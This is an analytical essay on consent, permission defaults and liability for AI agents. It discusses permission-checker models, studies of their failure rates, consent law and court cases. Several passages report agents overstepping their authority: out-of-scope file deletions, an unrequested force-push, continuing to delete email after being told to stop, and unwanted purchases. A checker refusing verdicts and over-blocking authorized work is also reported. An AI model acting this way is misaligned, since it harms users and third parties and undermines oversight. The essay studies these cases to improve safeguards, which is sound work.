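Providers are well placed to set defaults because they can see how thousands of users get into trouble, but no single policy suits everyone. Michael and Roesner imagine an agent that sends passport details only to recognized airlines. This rule would be too strict for a customer of a small specialist travel company and too permissive for someone who never wants an agent to share her passport. Providers also have their own interest in broad permissions, which research has mostly ignored. Only one of the 21 proposals in the survey tries to protect private data from the provider.

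A provider can reasonably choose restrictive defaults on a user's behalf, but it needs her actual decision for permissive ones. If an agent can't read her bank statements until she allows it, she suffers at most some inconvenience. If it can read them by default, it may be acting without her permission, and her failure to change the setting is poor evidence that she agreed. The law draws a similar distinction for powers of attorney.

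In Yan's experiment, about two-thirds or more of the people who judged every action separately refused each of the seven overreach actions except the phone call to the airport. This suggests that a default against unrequested spending, publishing, permanent deletion and reading of private data would have suited most of them. The experiment had no preselected options, so it didn't test whether people would have kept such a default or switched it off.

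Yan proposes a short countdown for actions the user can reverse, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels. The user's silence wouldn't be consent, but the countdown would be reasonable for minor steps in a task the user has already requested, such as moving a newsletter to the trash, and bad for purchases.

Permissions should expire by default, because people rarely remember to remove the ones they have stopped using. AP2 recommends that a mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish the task. Email and file permissions could work the same way, ending when the task is done unless the user extends them.

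At work, the person who uses the agent may not be the right person to set its limits. Sharma and Grossman note that a company might leave permissions to supervisors or its legal department. That seems right for the company's money and files, since an employee has no authority of her own to grant access to them. It would be worse for a personal agent, because the user has to live with the results.

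Strict defaults can also backfire. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with permission checks bypassed, and more people will bypass them if the default keeps blocking work they have asked for. The safest default probably lets the requested task run freely and strictly limits everything else, although it is difficult for software to tell the two apart.

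## Can another model decide on the user's behalf?

A permission checker is a model that tries to separate the task a user asked for from everything else an agent might do. It compares each proposed action with the user's words and a written policy, then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. It doesn't tire of permission prompts as a person does, and the user doesn't have to write any rules before it can start. But tests of these checkers have given very different results depending on whether an action looked dangerous or merely exceeded what the user had authorized.

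### How a checker decides

The best-documented checker is the one in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation describes a fixed order of steps. The user's rules come first, and a matching rule usually determines the outcome. Of the remaining actions, most that only read something or edit files in the working folder run without review. The checker reviews the rest.

Anthropic explained in March 2026 that the checker has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. That material includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the checker into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already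 approved.

The default policy has more than twenty rules for what to block, such as irreversible deletions and sending data to a service the user never mentioned. The checker also has to decide whether the user's words authorize the action. Under its instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and a question like "can we fix this?" does not count as an order.

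A user can lift many blocks by telling the agent to go ahead, but she has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. Saying "You can force-push" doesn't let the agent overwrite the history of a shared branch, because she hasn't said which branch. Her approval normally covers one action. Approval this narrow is close to the specific permission that severe or irreversible actions need.

When the checker blocks something, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

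Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview that developers had to turn on themselves, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Auto mode became the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps too. The company's published test data come only from Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence about how well a checker handles someone's email or shopping.

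### Dangerous commands and unauthorized ones

In the experiment where paid testers caught 13.6% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, Anthropic's checker blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers caught. Its success rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

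*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. It tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 routine tasks, such as canceling computing jobs and deleting old files. The tasks came from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which had tested Claude Code's checker on deliberately ambiguous requests. Each task has an answer key that lists what the agent may change, and any action that changes something else counts as out of scope.

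Claude Code's checker approved 54% of its agent's out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. The checkers also blocked between 10% and 37% of authorized actions. None blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones, so on these tasks their decisions had little detectable connection to what the user was supposed to have allowed. The samples were small, though, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code.

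The gap probably exists because the two studies tested different abilities. A command to wipe a live database looks dangerous whoever asked for it, while a command to delete a folder of old test results looks routine, even if the folder belongs to someone else and deleting it would be overreach. In Yang and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to delete stale files from a range of past experiments. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this. The agent tries to delete someone else's files, and the checker approves.

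Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only limits like this one, which appeared neither in the request nor in the results of the agent's earlier commands. Counting all of these as the checkers' mistakes is a little harsh, because the answer key contained information they didn't have. Still, a sensible assistant who found a colleague's files on the list would probably have asked before deleting them. By Anthropic's standard, a target the agent picked itself is also unauthorized.

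A stronger model doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues sent the same actions to a stronger model from each company, approvals of out-of-scope actions rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 out of 35 for Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. In another set of tasks, those refusals led Claude Code to block 134 of 224 authorized actions, up from 23.

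Giving the checker more information about the files and jobs didn't help overall either. Across ten model setups, it approved an average of 58% of out-of-scope actions with the usual information and 59% after the researchers added earlier results and details such as each object's owner. Knowing that a folder belongs to a colleague helps only if the checker also knows that colleagues' folders are off limits.

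### What changes when the limits are explicit

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits. One of these sentences allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a user called Alex and to one part of the project. The checkers judged the same recorded actions again, with and without the added sentence.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Authorized actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
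|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The checkers became both safer and less obstructive, which is unusual because reducing one kind of error normally increases the other. Claude Code's starting figure is higher here than the earlier 54% because its checker's answers vary between runs. In three runs with the original requests, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

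The agents also behaved better when the limits were stated. In the original runs, 91 of 384 tasks ended with out-of-scope changes. When the agents repeated all 384 tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions. Claude Code also left things exactly as the answer key required in 94% of its tasks, up from 25%. Much of the benefit of a clear limit therefore comes from the agents' own behavior, before a checker reviews anything.

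The researchers took the limits from the answer key, so these results show what is possible when the limits are complete and correct. They didn't test partial or mistaken limits, which most users would write. In Yan's experiment, few people set firm limits even when asked to.

Some errors remained even with perfect instructions. Codex's checker rates both how well the user has authorized an action and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions low on authorization. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because it judged the action reversible or small. Approving actions for those reasons may be a reasonable way to limit damage, but it doesn't check consent, because a harmless action can still be unauthorized.

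Other errors occurred because the checker couldn't read the results of earlier commands. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in an earlier result. Even with the limits stated, models in the researchers' own test setup missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they couldn't read those results, and 4% when they could. Anthropic had found that adding results and the agent's own messages made its checker worse at catching overreach. The two findings may be compatible, since Yang and colleagues saw a clear overall benefit only when the limits were explicit.

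### When the user's words seem to cover an action

Anthropic's own data suggest a similar weakness. In March, the company tested its checker on 52 actions from real employee sessions, all cases in which Claude had gone too far. The checker let about nine of them (17%) through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the checker took this as permission for a force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned. Anthropic calls such remarks "approval-shaped evidence".

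The second stage of review made these misses more common. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of ordinary work. Adding the second stage cut unnecessary blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is overreach, then in 100,000 actions the first stage alone would catch about 93 of the 100 cases of overreach and block about 8,500 harmless actions. Both stages together would catch 83 and block about 400. Catching the other ten would mean about 8,100 more unnecessary blocks, and users who faced that many would probably switch the checker off.

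Anthropic considers the 17% a big improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. Few people seem to review that carefully.

Users can help the checker by stating limits as they work. If a user writes "don't push", the checker should block pushes until she lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that it no longer applies. But the checker has to read the instruction from the conversation at each check, and compaction can remove it, which happened to Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

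Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions. This saves time, but a question is often the only way to learn about a limit the user hasn't stated. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the scope is uncertain, although they didn't measure how many questions that would take.

### Predicting the user's answer

A model can predict what a user would say instead of interpreting what she has said. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, tested this on decisions about sharing personal data. The researchers asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary assistant by each answering 20 questions about sharing particular data with particular tools, such as a Social Security number with a tax program. Participants could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for this time only, with a request to ask again.

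The researchers then built a predictor from two parts. A language model received each person's background, attitudes to privacy and some of their earlier answers. A second program looked for other people who had answered similarly, to suggest what that person would choose. The predictor was correct on 85.1% of all decisions, and on 94.4% of decisions in the roughly one quarter where its confidence was highest.

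The 85.1% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always shared would have been right in the 69% of tested decisions where participants had agreed to share. Without any of a person's earlier answers, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, though it did refuse some requests. Answers about one to four tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%. Even the full version would have shared 15.2% of the data that people had said never to share. Its accuracy on payment details was only 59%, mostly because it refused to share details that people would have shared.

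The test also included only "always" and "never" answers. On average, participants gave one of these less than half the time, and otherwise wanted the assistant to ask again. Wu and colleagues had a good reason to exclude the ask-again answers, since they wanted to learn which decisions people would automate. But this means the accuracy figure doesn't cover the cases where people most clearly wanted to decide for themselves.

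Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, found that models predicted individuals' choices less accurately than the majority's. They asked 307 smartphone users in the US and UK to describe their attitudes to sharing information and then decide which permissions to give various apps. The best general-purpose model matched the majority's choice in 86% of tasks. GPT-4o matched an individual's decisions 66% of the time without that person's description and about 70% with it. The match ranged from 22% to 100% across users. Newer models might do better, but no model can fully correct for the fact that some participants' choices contradicted their own descriptions.

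When GPT-4o disagreed with a participant about whether to allow access, the participant often changed sides after reading its reasons. About 60% of those who had allowed access accepted its refusal, while 27% of those who had refused accepted its decision to allow. Groschupp and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had pointed out something the participants had missed or had just been persuasive.

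### Whether a prediction can be consent

Even a perfect prediction that a user would agree isn't consent, just as knowing that a neighbor would lend you her car doesn't entitle you to take it without asking. Like a human agent, a model that checks an agent's actions can use a prediction to interpret the user's instruction, but not as a substitute for an instruction the user never gave.

European data protection law makes a similar distinction. Morel and Fischer-Hübner (2023), in *Automating privacy decisions*, argue that letting software consent for a user is probably incompatible with the GDPR, because valid consent requires an affirmative act by the user. They reach the same conclusion about a proposal to delay sharing the data so that the user has time to object. Software can still recommend an answer for the user to confirm. Automatic refusals are much easier to justify, because the GDPR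 specifically allows people to exercise their right to object by automated means.

As with default settings, a wrong refusal usually does less harm than a wrong grant. Favoring refusals also seems workable. When Groschupp and colleagues let GPT-4o allow access only if it was completely confident, it handled 64% of requests without granting anything that the user would have refused. But about 30% of its decisions refused something the user would have allowed.

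### Whether switching on a checker is blanket consent

A user who turns on a checker is better understood as authorizing the task she described and adding a safeguard against the agent exceeding it. If she were instead agreeing to whatever the checker lets through, she would have authorized all of its mistakes, including the force-push that nobody requested. A business owner who hires an auditor to check the bookkeeper's payments hasn't approved every payment the auditor fails to question. Similarly, a checker's approval gives the agent only technical permission to act.

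People can knowingly let someone else decide for them if they understand roughly which decisions they are handing over and how that person will make them. Claude Code partly meets this condition, since users can print the checker's default rules and add their own. But they can't easily predict how the checker will interpret their words, because its decisions about the same 24 actions varied. If a user connects her whole mailbox, asks the agent to "sort things out" and relies on the checker to supply the limits, she has come close to giving blanket consent. The study by Yang and colleagues suggests that checkers are bad at supplying limits that nobody has stated.

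Many people with a checker never chose to use one, because auto mode became their default. Most had presumably been approving actions by hand. Anthropic argues that they are safer now, and its experiment supports this for obviously dangerous commands. Greater safety is a good reason to install a safeguard, but it doesn't mean those users chose to let a model decide for them. Morel and Fischer-Hübner think people should have to turn on fully automated decisions themselves. Claude Code already asks some users who had chosen a different mode whether they want to switch, so it could easily ask the others too.

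## Who else must consent, and who bears the loss when an agent goes too far?

A permission checker looks for the limits a user set, but some limits on an agent don't depend on her wishes. Consent waives a right, and people can waive only their own rights. The user who asked her agent to clean up old branches could consent to losing her own code, but not her colleagues' code. An agent can therefore do exactly what its user wanted and still wrong someone else.

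### People whose messages and photographs an agent uses

AFP's story about Jack Luo's dating profile, carried by The Star, also describes June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had never used an agent and didn't use dating apps. Her photographs appeared on the third "most wanted" profile on MoltMatch, which was under the name June Wu and had nine matches. She told AFP she felt vulnerable "because I did not give consent", and she wanted the profile taken down. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account containing her pictures.

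If Chun is right, the agent may not have overreached. Whoever set it up may have understood every setting and wanted this result. The conditions for a standing authorization are all about the user, so meeting them shows that the user has no complaint but doesn't settle whether Chong has one.

An agent that reads email handles other people's information. It can't ask every sender for consent, but it mostly doesn't need to. Someone who writes to a friend about her divorce expects the friend to keep the message, search for it later and perhaps get help with a reply, but not to post it online. A reasonable test is that the user could do the same thing herself without wronging the sender, and that the agent adds no use the sender wouldn't expect. Drafting a reply usually passes this test, but training a company's model on the message does not, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission has objected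 to that use.

The GDPR makes a similar distinction. It exempts an individual's purely personal or household activities, so a user in the EU can generally keep her friends' messages without a legal ground. The company that supplies the agent isn't covered by this exemption, so it needs its own legal ground for processing the friends' data, and the user can't consent on her friends' behalf. The EU's Court of Justice also held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that the exemption doesn't cover publishing people's details on a website open to anyone, as a fake dating profile would.

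Some laws require consent from everyone involved. California, for example, prohibits recording a confidential phone call unless everyone on it consents. A user who lets an agent record her calls has given only one of the permissions it needs.

### Websites that refuse agents

Website operators want to control who enters their systems and how. The main legal test so far is Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI agent that can shop through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon says it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity evaded it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

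Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized the access, whether or not its customers had. On this view, an agent needs permission from both the customer and the company that runs the site to enter the customer's account.

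The Ninth Circuit soon put the ban on hold and lifted it on August 4. Its reasoning, set out in Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's computer. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the page, but only the browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose customers to criminal liability.

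Calling the agent a tool protects Perplexity here, but it makes the customer the one who acted. According to a footnote in the decision, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the customers instead.

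The decision may also be less useful to other providers. Each of OpenAI's dots uses a browser on a cloud computer, so the provider presumably connects to the shop directly. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to avoid direct connections.

Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that website owners are the "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. That accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet connects to Amazon.

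Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse, the evening before. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a popup told users the agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Very few customers will have read them. Amazon also says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods.

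### Whether users may delegate the access they have

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent. The agent needs no entitlement of its own, because it only exercises the user's. In return, it should declare its purpose and whom it acts for. Platforms should disclose how they treat agents. They should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means.

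This is persuasive for shopping, where people have always sent spouses and assistants, but it doesn't follow for every entitlement. A gym member can't send her brother in her place, and a student can't send a friend to sit an exam. Amazon can reply that it offered its customers only the right to shop for themselves. Pointing out that customers didn't read the terms doesn't fully answer this, because Amazon is withholding its own consent as well as relying on theirs.

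Whether a shop should be free to withhold consent is partly an economic question. Zhang and Xu (2026) model three arrangements in *Delegation Rights*. In one, platforms can block agents at will. A platform can then wait until users and providers have invested in making an agent work on its site, and threaten to exclude the agent unless the platform gets a share of the gains. Users and providers foresee this and invest less. In another, users have an unconditional right to delegate. Providers then spend too little on safety, because other people bear some of the harm from privacy leaks and overloaded systems.

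Zhang and Xu prefer "certified delegation", under which a platform couldn't refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met standards for authorization, revocability, auditing, data minimization and security. The platform could still refuse agents that didn't meet those standards. This right of access also wouldn't protect an agent that exposed third parties' data beyond what its task required, so the proposal accommodates June Chong's claim as well as Amazon's.

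Their simulations use illustrative values, so they clarify the argument but don't show how large these effects are. Certification also depends on who writes the standard, since a shop with its own AI assistant would have reason to make that standard hard to meet. Still, agents should identify themselves, because a user can't waive a website's interest in knowing who is visiting. Doing so currently makes them easier to block, and the compromise solves that problem. According to Pattison and colleagues, X's head of product has threatened to ban users who experiment with OpenClaw-style access, so the user could lose her account too.

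### When a payment counts as unauthorized in the US

An agent with access to a shop can spend money. In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E protect consumers from unauthorized debit card payments and bank transfers. A payment is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

When a thief uses someone's debit card, the cardholder owes at most $50 if she reports the loss within two business days of learning of it, and usually at most $500 if she reports it later. She can owe more for later payments if she doesn't report an unauthorized payment within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it. Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, doesn't raise these limits.

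Under Regulation E, a payment doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer voluntarily gave the person who made it an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to her account, unless she had already told the bank that this person may no longer make payments. The official commentary applies this rule even when the person exceeds the authority she gave him. If a woman gives her nephew her debit card and PIN to buy groceries and he buys a television, the bank doesn't have to refund her.

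An AI agent could put her in the same position. If the agent is only a tool, the bank can say that she made the payment herself. If the provider made the payment, the bank can say that she gave the provider her credentials. Neither of these obvious readings of Regulation E helps her much, though courts may find a better one, since the regulation was written before AI agents existed.

Her case should be stronger if the agent never held her credentials and received only a token for one purchase. It should also be stronger if a criminal took over the agent, since the commentary treats payments as unauthorized when someone got the access device through fraud or robbery.

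A credit cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, but the commentary again leaves her liable if someone she gave the card to exceeds his authority. She can separately dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, usually within 60 days of the statement. If her agent orders a coat she didn't want, refusing the delivery could help her dispute the charge, but this right wouldn't help if a hotel provided exactly the room the agent booked.

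### When a user can undo a mistaken order

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual cancel a mistaken order made through someone else's electronic agent, such as a shop's ordering software, if the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. When she learns of the error, she must promptly tell the shop that she didn't mean to be bound and take reasonable steps to return the goods. She can't cancel if she has used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms.

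Suppose a woman types "11" instead of "1" and the shop immediately sends her 11 coats. She can cancel if she acts promptly. If the shop had first shown her a page that said "11 coats" and let her change the number, the typo wouldn't entitle her to cancel.

The rule probably doesn't cover a mistake by her own AI agent. The official comments limit the rule to human error and treat an electronic agent's mistake as a system error. She could argue that her vague instruction was a human error, but she made that error with her own agent, not the shop's.

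Another part of section 10 looks more useful. If two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. A signed payment mandate could count as such a procedure. If it allows one pair of shoes and the shop accepts an order for ten without checking the mandate, the user has a good argument for canceling. Without such a procedure, she has to rely on the general law of mistake. If the mistake was hers alone, that law usually helps her only if the shop caused it or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

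### The position in the UK and the EU

The EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 give more weight to the payer's consent. A payment is authorized only if the payer has consented to it in the way she agreed with her bank. Online payments usually need strong customer authentication, which checks two of three things: something she knows, something she has and something she is, such as a fingerprint. The check must normally be tied to a specific amount and payee.

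A wallet that requires a face scan before each purchase fits these rules easily, but an agent that pays overnight fits less well. There are exemptions, though. In the EU, for example, a bank can skip the check for some remote payments of up to €30.

If she denies authorizing a payment, the bank has to prove that it was authenticated, and a record that someone used her credentials isn't necessarily enough. Banks normally have to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to €50 of the loss in the EU or £35 in the UK, and more if she was grossly negligent or deliberately broke her duty to protect her credentials. She could therefore lose this protection too if she types her banking password into an agent. If the agent follows the agreed procedure but buys the wrong thing, the bank can still argue that she consented.

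Another rule suits standing authorizations unusually well. A payer can get back an authorized payment that a shop collected if she hadn't approved the exact amount, it was more than she could reasonably have expected, and she asks within eight weeks. This is close to the condition that an action's cost must be foreseeable, but it doesn't help if the agent buys the wrong coat at a normal price. EU lawmakers agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace much of the directive, but it doesn't apply yet.

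### What payment records can prove

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of an order from her account, the agent's provider has her instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The agent may have used an access token she approved weeks earlier, so the shop could not have known that she had told it not to buy.

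The Agent Payments Protocol's signed records can fill part of this gap because they can show what information each party received and what limits the user approved. They would be strong evidence against a shop that ignored her price limit, but they don't settle who pays if the agent misunderstood her when it drafted that limit. A shop that accepts an old access token instead of a mandate can still sell her the shirt.

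Luitel proposes that the provider keep the original request, turn it into limits that other companies can check, and show her those limits before the agent starts. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents like these to keep real-time records. It would also direct the US standards agency to find or develop ways to verify delegation, but it doesn't expressly require evidence that connects the records of different companies.

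Jenkins and colleagues point out that logs detailed enough to establish responsibility can also become surveillance. A shop needs proof that the user set a $30 limit, but it doesn't need the emails that led her agent to look for a shirt.

### Who should bear the loss

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a family that gives an agent $5,000 to plan a vacation. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is authorized and every company delivers what the agent ordered, so the usual rules on fraud and failed deliveries don't determine who should pay. Wagman, who founded an AI company, suggests asking who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

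Suppose an agent makes an unwanted $200 booking once in every 1,000 tasks, which is an average loss of 20 cents per task. The effect of making each party pay depends on what it can do about this:

- The user could check every task for 30 seconds. If her time is worth $54 an hour, this costs 45 cents, so she is better off not checking even if she would catch every mistake.
- The provider could make the agent ask before nonrefundable bookings. If this costs 2 cents per task and prevents three-quarters of the mistakes, it saves 15 cents.
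- The merchant could allow free cancellation for a few hours. If this costs 5 cents per task and prevents half of the loss, it saves 10 cents.

If the user pays, the mistakes continue, because she has no worthwhile way to stop them and the provider's only reason to fix them is its reputation. Jenkins and colleagues say that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, access to the relevant information and the authority to act. A user who is asleep while her agent books flights has the authority but little else. But making her pay gives her a reason to write clear instructions and avoid blanket consent, and it is fair when she gave no hint of the limit she had in mind.

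If the provider pays, it has a reason to improve its defaults, its prompts and the agent itself. It also has the user's instruction, which the shop and the bank usually don't. But people may claim refunds for purchases they simply regret, and providers may respond by raising prices or making agents refuse useful work. Liability should therefore depend on whether the action went beyond what a sensible assistant would have understood the instruction to allow, not on whether the user was happy. With software like OpenClaw, which users set up themselves, it may be unclear which company counts as the provider.

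If the merchant pays, it has a reason to offer clear confirmations and easy returns. In the example, free cancellation would leave it with costs of 15 cents per task (5 cents for the cancellations and 10 cents in remaining losses). A merchant that earns less than that per task from an agent's orders would do better to refuse agents. If the bank pays, it would probably decline more payments, including many that users wanted, because it sees the amount and the payee but not the user's request.

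A sensible division of losses would make each party responsible for the limits it could see. The provider should pay for the shirt, because it had an instruction not to buy. A shop that sends ten pairs of shoes when the mandate was for one should take them back, and a payment company that ignores a price limit should cover the excess. The user should pay for an ordinary purchase that her words reasonably covered. When card companies introduced chips, they similarly made whichever side hadn't adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards.

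The user also shouldn't have to wait for a refund while companies argue over who is liable. EU and UK law has a model for this. If an unauthorized payment goes through a licensed payment initiation service, the customer's bank refunds her first and then recovers the money from the service if the service was at fault.

Providers will soon face stricter liability in the EU for some other losses. A revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require the victim to prove negligence. It covers injuries, damaged property and the destruction of personal data, but not purely financial losses such as the cost of an unwanted hotel booking. It might help the man whose agent permanently deleted his father's letter, if he could prove a defect and a loss that the law compensates.

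These arrangements do little for June Chong, who had no contract with any of the companies. A refund policy written for users won't compensate other people harmed by the users' agents, so those people need their own claims against whoever used or published their information.

### When revocation, notice and reversal come too late

Revoking consent stops only future actions, and only if the revocation reaches a party that can stop them. Summer Yue told her agent to stop, and it kept deleting email. Telling an agent to stop spending doesn't notify the bank, and under Regulation E a customer is liable for transfers made by someone she gave access to until she notifies the bank. To stop a regular debit, an American consumer must normally tell the bank at least three business days before it is due, while an agent can make a purchase in seconds.

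Notice is useful only while the user can still act on it. US airlines have long had to let customers who book at least a week ahead either cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or hold the fare for that long without paying. If an agent books a family's flights for the wrong weekend and tells them within an hour, they could therefore often fix the mistake, but a weekly summary would arrive too late.

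Purchases of ordinary goods are the easiest to reverse. Consumers in the EU and UK can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of receiving it, without giving a reason. Since June 2026, EU traders have also had to provide a function for withdrawing from the contract online. These rights exclude hotel rooms for specific dates and most passenger transport, which are some of the things people most want agents to book. The US has no general equivalent for online purchases, so whether a buyer can cancel depends largely on the shop's policy.

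Some actions have no useful remedy afterward. Deleting a sent email from the user's account doesn't remove it from the recipient's, and taking down Chong's profile won't recover copies of her photographs. A short delay before sending gives someone a chance to catch an obvious mistake, but only if they look. Before an agent shares a photograph or secret that belongs to someone else, that person's consent matters as well as the user's.
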